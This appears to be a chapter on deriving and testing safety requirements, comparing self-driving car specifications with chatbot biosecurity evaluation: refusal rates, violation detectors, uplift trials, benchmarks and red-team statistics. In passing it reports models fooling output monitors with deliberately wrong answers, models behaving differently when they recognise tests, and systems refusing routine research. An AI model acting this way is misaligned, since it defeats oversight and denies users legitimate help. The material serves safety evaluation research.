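Engineers next divide the work of meeting a constraint among the system's parts, some of which may have learned their behaviour from data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe this step in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York. In their example, a car's object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This first version of the requirement does not yet mention machine learning, but it should take account of the system's other parts. The requirement on the detector can be less strict if a radar or a human driver would catch some of its mistakes.

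The engineers then translate it into statements about the model's output. The box that the detector draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The position must be correct to within 5 pixels. The detector must identify anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and throughout the expected range of lighting.

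A tester can check these statements, but a system that meets them may still not meet the original requirement. If "accuracy" means the share of video frames that the detector classifies correctly, a detector that never reports anybody would score 0.93 on footage in which 93% of the frames contain no people. If it means the share of people detected, the danger depends on how the misses are distributed. A detector that misses each person in 7% of frames will soon detect them in another frame, but if it misses 7% of people throughout the car's approach, the car may hit them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require a separate validation step, in which experts review the translated requirements or engineers test them in simulation.

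Although a programmer can write down the correct brake command for every speed and distance, nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or half hidden by a van, while a poster of a person is not a pedestrian. Engineers train a detector because they lack such a rule. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend and the explicit requirements that developers can build to and verify.

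Data partly fills this gap. Each labelled image specifies the right answer for one case, and training generalises from these cases to a rule that nobody has written. The engineer can place requirements on the data. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the car, this could mean images taken from the height of its cameras, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and by street light. It also means a labelling rule, such as recording a pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the road.

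Such details can change what the model learns. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for reading eye scans made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion rather than by majority vote. In another case, 93.6% of the patients in the training data for a kidney-failure model were male, which a requirement for balance would have exposed before training. But data is a poor substitute for a specification where safety matters most, because it contains few rare events. For example, a set of a million street scenes may not include one person lying on the road.

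Engineers can limit the damage a learned component can cause by specifying the parts of the system around it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and their movements, not pixels. It proposes that a detector should report each pedestrian with its uncertainty and the conditions under which the report is reliable, and should be able to answer "unknown". The car's other components can then slow it down when the answer is uncertain.

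Another option is to restrict where people may use the component. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that Autopilot could not identify a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the maker must either ensure that the system can detect such predictable obstacles or confine it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Restricting use doesn't require anyone to specify what a lorry looks like.

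### A safe following distance

Engineers can complete the derivation once the car has a measured gap and two speeds. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) define the safe distance, which STPA left undefined. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, expresses drivers' legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics. They promise that a car will never cause a collision, but not that it will never be in one.

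A gap is safe, by their definition, if the follower avoids a collision even when three things go badly. The leader brakes as hard as the model allows, the follower accelerates throughout its response time, and it then brakes only as hard as its guaranteed minimum. With simplified symbols, the smallest safe distance d is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
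| v | Follower's speed | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| u | Leader's speed | 30 m/s |
| t | Follower's response time | 0.5 s |
| a | Follower's greatest acceleration during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b | Follower's least braking afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Leader's greatest braking | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the leader's braking distance, which is subtracted because the leader keeps moving forward as it brakes. If the result is negative, d is zero. In the example, d is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

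The specification therefore requires that whenever the gap falls below d, the car responds within t and then brakes at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the one ahead. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and from that moment the response prevents a collision until the danger is over. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation of the distance, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the model formally.

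The proof holds only under its assumptions. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises to about 94 metres. A car that kept the original 83 metres would, in the worst case, hit the leader at about 34 km/h, even though it had followed its specification. The assumption about the car's own brakes matters more. If a wet road cuts the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the car needs about 124 metres. The proof also depends on the leader not reversing and on the sensors measuring the gap and speeds correctly.

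Mobileye, the company where the three developed the model, has been less careful about these conditions. Its *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car using the model "will never cause an accident". This may be true by definition, since under the model the following car is not responsible for a collision when the car in front brakes harder than assumed, but the collision could still injure the driver in front.

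Engineers could make the assumption safer by choosing a larger value for B, but the car would then have to keep a longer gap. At the extreme, it would assume that every vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the gap in the example would be 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow with such gaps, and they want regulation to set the values. Choosing B therefore involves the same kind of public decision as choosing an acceptable level of risk.

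One answer to the worry about assumptions is to standardise them. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a car's safety model must consider. These assumptions concern how those road users move, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022). A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), covers how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a traffic situation unfolds and validate the choice. Manufacturers can also monitor the assumptions by recording how hard the vehicles ahead of their cars brake. If one hard stop in 100,000 exceeds 8 m/s², engineers can include that frequency in their estimate of residual risk.

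This answer is partly convincing. A shared list lets regulators and rival companies criticise the same assumptions, and records from the road can correct them. But the IEEE working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group also excludes perception errors from the standard, so a car can comply and still fail to detect the vehicle ahead.

### The same derivation for biological weapons

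The first steps also work for the chatbot, where the loss is deaths from a biological attack. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of a nuclear power station, whose engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. Similarly, a chatbot's developer can control the text that the chatbot releases, but not who wants to attack or what equipment they own. The hazard is therefore that the chatbot gives an attacker real help, and the constraint is that the chatbot must not give that help.

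The specification is difficult to derive because the chatbot cannot tell whether a user is an "attacker" or whether an answer would give "real help". It therefore fails one of the conditions for safe control that Dobbe lists, which is that the controller must be able to determine the state of what it controls. The developer has to substitute something the system can examine, such as a written list of forbidden topics. The specification becomes "Whenever a request falls under a listed topic, do not answer it." Engineers can build to this and testers can check it once they agree on which requests fall under each topic.

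To show that this specification prevents the chatbot from contributing to an attack, the developer would need assumptions like these:

| Assumption | Nearest equivalent for the car | Obstacle to stating it with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All text that gives real help falls under a listed topic | The sensors measure the gap correctly | Many harmless answers may add up to real help, and new research opens new routes |
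| Attackers are few and have limited skill | The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Careful attackers leave no record, and nothing fixes an upper limit |
| Attackers will not find ways round the list | Other drivers will not exploit the gap | Attackers have every reason to try |
| The model runs only where the developer's rules apply | The car's software is the version that engineers checked | Someone may steal the model or run a copy without the rules |

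If the requirement is that no attack happens, the developer must also assume that an attacker whom the chatbot refuses cannot get the same help elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on libraries, other companies and models that anyone can download.

The assumptions made for the car may also be wrong, but physics limits the error. Even if the vehicle ahead stops instantly, the safe gap grows only from 83 to 139 metres. In the chatbot's equivalent worst case, any answer about biology might be the one an attacker lacked, and the only specification that covers this is to refuse all questions about biology. Attackers also adapt to the safeguard, while the driver ahead usually brakes for reasons unrelated to the car behind. As Doshi and colleagues note, a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

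Requirements are also harder to derive for a product with a wide range of uses. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that take spoken or written instructions, argues that existing hazard analyses start from a fixed list of functions and fail when users can ask for anything. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no such list. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent with three tools because they think precise safety requirements are difficult to state for general-purpose agents.

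A developer can respond by changing the environment, which Jackson calls "environment engineering" and regards as the only way to meet a requirement that depends on facts the machine cannot sense. For instance, the developer could require users to prove their identity and their employment at a recognised laboratory before the system answers their questions on the listed topics. The system can check whether an account is verified, so the specification becomes "Whenever the account is unverified, do not answer a request on a listed topic."

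The assumption about attackers then becomes two assumptions. For the listed topics, the developer must assume that verified scientists will neither misuse the answers nor lend out their accounts. An auditor can at least contact these scientists and their employers, although a credential does not reveal intentions. For all other topics, the developer must still assume that no combination of permitted answers gives an attacker real help.

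## Defining a violation and detecting it

Testers can use a requirement such as "do not answer a request on a listed topic" only if they can tell when a chatbot has broken it. To measure how often it does, they need a definition of what counts as a violation, a unit of exposure such as a conversation (or a mile, for a self-driving car), a violation detector with known error rates, and a stated population of situations. A violation detector is the rule, classifier or human judge that decides whether a given behaviour broke the requirement.

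The finished requirement on the recruitment agent specifies the event, the unit and the population. It lacks only a detector, which could be a program that checks each outgoing message against the recruitment database and the hiring team's list.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a chatbot's harm rate depends on the model, but also on how testers provoke it, how they score its answers, which threat they have in mind and how they choose their samples. A change to any of these four testing choices can change the measured rate even if the system stays the same.

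Even a careful report can leave unclear which unit its violation rate uses. Anthropic reported that on four of 328 test prompts (1.2%), its older chatbot Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that it did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, and it could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

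A clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for another unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. When Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary users. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so it is unknown how well the test prompts represent them.

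### From collisions to dispositions

Some kinds of risk meet these conditions much better than others. The table ranks five, from the easiest to measure to the hardest.

| Kind of risk | Example of a violation | Unit of exposure | Detector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical event | The car touches the vehicle ahead | Mile driven | Impact sensors, repair records | Light contact may leave no record |
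| Action at an interface | The agent emails a client's file to a stranger | Outgoing message | Software that checks labels and addresses | Labels may be wrong or missing |
| Content of an answer | The chatbot explains a listed topic | Answer or conversation | Classifier or expert reader | Readers disagree about borderline answers |
| Contribution to later human harm | An answer enables an attack | Attempt by a malicious user | No direct one | The harm is rare, comes late and has several causes |
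| Disposition of the model | The model would deceive its developers if that served its goals | None agreed | No direct one | No single output settles the matter |

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under particular conditions, which may never arise in a test. Testers have to infer it from behaviour in many situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

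Developers can often replace a risk with one higher up the table. For example, they forbid answers on listed topics instead of contributions to an attack. Expert readers can check for such answers, but developers are then assuming that the answers are linked to the harm.

### What detector errors do to a rate

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true rate of violations and q is the share of all cases that the detector flags, then:

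q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts real violations and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction that epidemiologists use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Testers run it on a chatbot's answers to 100,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. The table compares a chatbot that just meets the earlier limit of one answered attempt in 36,500 with one that answers one in 20.

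| | Limit just met | One in 20 answered |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| Real violations | About 3 | 5,000 |
| Real violations flagged | About 2 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | About 400 | 380 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.6% | 92% |

The classifier works well for the careless chatbot. The correction turns its observed rate of 4.88% back into 5%. For the other chatbot, the correction is right on average but useless in any single run, because chance moves the number of false alarms up or down by about 20. A run with 420 flags gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, eight times the limit, and a run with 380 gives a negative rate.

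Uncertainty about the classifier's false-alarm rate makes this worse. If the true rate is 0.41% of harmless answers instead of 0.40%, the classifier produces ten extra false alarms, more than three times the number of real violations. Testers would need millions of reliably labeled harmless answers to rule out an error even a quarter of that size.

Experts can read all 402 or so flagged answers to weed out false alarms, but they can also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless answers, they add eight false violations to the two or three real ones. Testers therefore have to measure the experts' errors as well, for instance by mixing in answers whose status they already know. A second reader helps only if the two make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both follow the same ambiguous guideline. Reading the flagged answers also doesn't recover any violations that the classifier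 missed.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had at least four experts score each plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The experts did not know whether the plan's writer had used an AI model. If two scores differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale, the researchers added another expert.

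Automatic checkers need the same scrutiny. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of safeguards for biology assistants, tested its answer checkers on responses not used to develop them, and none qualified. The study therefore reports which requests the safeguards blocked, but makes no claim about how much harmful content they removed. Models can also fool checkers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models answered harmful requests with material that sounded dangerous but was deliberately wrong, and it fooled every output monitor the researchers tried.

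Some tasks allow a more objective check. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, recommends testing the agent's output with a program rather than having a human or model grade it. This works when the output is a file with known correct properties, but not when the question is whether a page of advice would help a beginner.

### Question sets, refusal rates and red teams

Researchers have four main ways to study whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons: question sets, refusal rates, expert red teaming and controlled trials. These methods measure different things, and none involves observing an actual attack.

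Question sets measure what a model knows. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But experts wrote such questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer.

Refusal rates measure whether a system answers, regardless of what it knows. A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on hazardous ones, so the rate is informative only alongside the refusal rate for legitimate requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One hazardous task asked how to produce an unnamed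 protein, and only the attached file revealed that it was a toxin.

The 16 systems tested, each a combination of a model and agent software, refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they reacted to alarming words more than to the biology. Most refusals came from filters that providers run separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. A developer could raise the refusal rate on hazardous tasks by making such a filter stricter, even if the filter got no better at distinguishing them from routine ones.

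Wintermute and colleagues do not think every system should accept the routine tasks. Some could have harmful uses, and how many to refuse is a policy choice. But few policies would require a system to refuse to help with antivenom research while helping to produce the toxin.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model. One reproducible success proves that the model can give such help. A failure is harder to interpret, because the specialists may have lacked skill or time. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the same team first attacks a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the team succeeds nine times in ten against that model, its failure against a new one is good evidence that the new one lacks the ability, provided the team seldom reports success against models that are in fact acceptable. These two conditions amount to high sensitivity and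 high specificity, with the red team as the detector. Laboratories often build suitable reference models, but Kaur finds that they almost never report the red team's success rate against them.

### Controlled trials of human uplift

Uplift trials measure harm most closely, because they test what people achieve with a model and not only what the model writes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers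 switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did better on cell culture, 69% to 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

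This result does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that one or two more in either group would have changed the findings. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. For a requirement that limits uplift, the most useful figure is the top of the range, 2.62, at which the models would have made success on a typical task more than twice as likely.

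A later check of the records changed the explanation of the result. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen the right materials for one of the core tasks. Only 12 of them completed it, which suggested that most had failed because they lacked practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong items, then used the wrong ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was up to 41%, not 21%. The loose definition of choosing the right materials had hidden the models' bad advice. The paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

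Models already help beginners much more with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of these tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A trial that recruits only novices would not detect this difference.

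Gupta and colleagues studied an intermediate step, writing an attack plan. In biology, 49 people planned with a pre-release model from the start and 90 planned with only a search engine. The next day, 45 of the 90 revised their plans with the model. To count as "material", uplift had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Uplift for the biological plans did not meet this test, although experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% of cases. Uplift for the radiological plans met it, and the developers added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

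The radiological result makes the biological one more credible, because it shows that the method can detect uplift. But requiring every condition to be met before reporting material uplift protects mainly against false alarms. If a real effect were significant for new plans but slightly too small for revised ones, the study would report no material uplift. To establish that uplift is below a limit, researchers would need to show that the whole range of plausible values lies below it.

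The most recent trial, a small study in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), departs furthest from that standard. It compared the company's new model with a rival, Kimi K3. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and assessors looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a marked outlier, yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift. The sample was too small to support that conclusion, because the study could have missed a real difference.

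For good trials, time is a bigger problem than cost. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for one leading biology question set, but it occupied four people for over a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR therefore proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model between trials.

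Even a precise uplift figure would not give the probability of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. This is only an estimate, but it is reasonable that the likelihood would not rise in proportion to uplift, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

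### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. It is valid if its score tracks the quality it is named for. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, raised an early doubt about the validity of safety benchmarks. The paper combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely the model's safety benchmark results followed that score. Results on many safety benchmarks followed it closely, so a company could present a generally more capable model as progress on safety.

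Such benchmarks still have some value despite this finding. If a more capable agent leaks fewer files because it understands its instructions better, the improvement is real. But it is dangerous to assume that the same progress extends to misuse, where greater ability can increase the risk.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only risks defined beforehand, and 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. On a benchmark that ignores severity, a model could improve its score by avoiding many minor failures while still committing the worst one.

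Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. An older Claude model failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those for hateful or toxic content. Real users asked for hateful content nearly three times as often, so the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about six times as high for hateful content as for self-harm. The calculation treats every unrefused request as equally harmful.

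Attack success rates are also hard to compare between companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Chouldechova and colleagues that differences in these rates often reflect how researchers measured them. Suppose two companies' models each give way to 1% of independent attempts. A company that counts single attempts reports 1%, while one that allows 100 tries per harmful request and counts any success reports 63%.

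### Whether safety belongs to the model

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether an output is harmful depends largely on context the model does not have. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, may contain the same words as an honest reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives. They concluded that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model, as email filters do, and that no test of the model alone can establish that it is safe.

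Wintermute and colleagues argue that a chatbot open to everyone and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard, and the evidence on refusals supports them. A model giving the same answers in both settings could be acceptable on the platform but unacceptable in the public chatbot.

Some properties of a model nevertheless limit the risk in any setting. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cannot produce a weapon design, no matter who asks. Companies long relied on this kind of limit. METR explains that they could help rule out biological risk by showing that a model scored below experts on biology questions. That argument puts an upper bound on the harm without assuming anything about how many attackers exist or what they want.

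The bound is only as good as the effort to find the model's full ability, and it has to account for whatever people might add to the model. Software that lets a model plan and use outside tools can make it more capable than it is alone, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Leading models now outperform experts on most of the biology tests, so their scores no longer rule anything out. For these models, a requirement on biological misuse has to cover the whole product, including its filters, its tools and the people allowed to use it. Unlike these controls, a limit on the model's ability still holds if someone steals the model and runs it without the filters.

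## Verification by testing

If testers can recognise a violation, they can check a limit on how often it occurs by running the system many times and counting the violations. Checking a limit of one violation in 100 trials takes a few hundred trials, but aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is impractical to check this way. The calculations in this section assume a detector that makes no mistakes, so they give the minimum amount of testing needed.

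### How many clean trials a limit needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure on another. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers want this chance to be small for any system that breaks the limit, so that such a system seldom passes. At 95% confidence, it may be at most 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

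n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Conversely, n trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Limit | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 36,500 (the chatbot's limit from the earlier risk budget) | About 110,000 |
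| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers in 2013) | 275 million miles |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 3 billion hours |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Verifying that the chatbot meets its limit would take about 50 times as many trials.

Any failure lengthens the test. If the chatbot answers one malicious attempt, the testers need about 173,000 attempts in total to support the same limit, and if it answers two, they need about 230,000. The testers must decide how many failures to allow before the test starts. A team that keeps extending the test until the system passes has more than a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit.

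A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. A chatbot that answers attempts at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 110,000 attempts without answering one. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance rises to 74%.

### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

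Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers remove its faults. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to test data from a real program. It predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less.

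Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

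Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another t hours without failing. A program would therefore have to run for a billion hours without failing to justify even odds that it will do so for another billion.

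Even at the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%, so they did not conclude that the limit was excessive. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, though its writers recognise that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

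Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing reduces the expected wait for a failure from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Testers can also check the chatbot's limit faster than real use would. At ten malicious attempts a day, 110,000 attempts would take 30 years, but testers can simulate them in parallel.

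### What driverless miles can show

Cars fall between these extremes, because minor crashes are common and deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

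Estimating the death rate to within 20% is much harder, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. It would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that a car's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

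The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are approximate because they come from the company's rounded figures.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
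|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Front-to-rear, with any injury | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |

The record is strong evidence that these cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment. The result for serious crashes is also convincing, although it depends on only three events. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is very likely at least 87%, even allowing for chance.

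The record does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the US average rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million required, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries. The US average is a poor benchmark too, because it includes freeways and motorcycles.

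The record also does not directly test the requirement that a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, because the front-to-rear figure includes crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car. This may be why the reduction is smaller.

Each of these claims applies only to driving similar to that in the data behind it. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, and the reduction in injury crashes varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A claim about driving on mountain roads in snow would need separate evidence.

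Kalra and Paddock argued that test driving could not prove safety before cars went on sale, and Waymo's mileage is consistent with that. Most of the evidence could accumulate only once the cars were sharing the road with the public. Waymo describes the data as retrospective and uses a separate safety case to decide when its cars are ready.

### The evidence in a clean chatbot test

A chatbot developer would prefer to have the evidence before release, since a single failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Kaur measures how much a clean test result should change someone's mind about a model. The method compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is at a worrying level p and that it is half of that. After n harmless answers, the odds in favour of the worrying rate should be multiplied by:

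[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of attack prompts, has 520 items. Suppose a system gives harmful answers either at a worrying rate or at half that rate. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on all 520 prompts cuts the odds that the system has the worrying rate by a factor of about 14. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall by less than a quarter, because harm that rare would probably not appear in 520 answers in either case.

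A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the harm is rare, but a clean result can be stronger when the harm is common. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100, the tester expects about five harmful answers in 520. Finding only one therefore favours the safer hypothesis and cuts the odds of the worrying rate by a factor of about seven. A clean result would cut them by twice that factor.

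Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, and counts a clean result as informative only if it at least halves the odds. This requires the worrying rate to be above ln 2 / (100,000 × ½), which is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. No feasible set of prompts is informative by this standard about rarer harms, and Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger sets.

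The chatbot's limit of one in 36,500 is only about twice this boundary. A clean run of 110,000 attempts would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 4.5. That may not be enough, depending on how bad it is to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad and the odds start even, they must fall by a factor of 100, which would take about 336,000 clean attempts for this limit.

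A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones needs far fewer trials. Suppose an expert red team elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and from 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to elicit harm from a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With individual prompts and a worrying harm rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to get the same evidence.

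If the team instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Even five failed campaigns by this team provide less evidence than one by the more discriminating team. Both teams have the same success rate against unsafe models, so a company that reports only this rate omits the success rate against acceptable models, which readers need to interpret a failed campaign.

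Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and real ones are hard to measure, especially the rate for acceptable models. A campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert tries a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Red teaming therefore works best for finding out whether a model can be made to do something at all, and it cannot show that the chatbot answers fewer than one attempt in 36,500.

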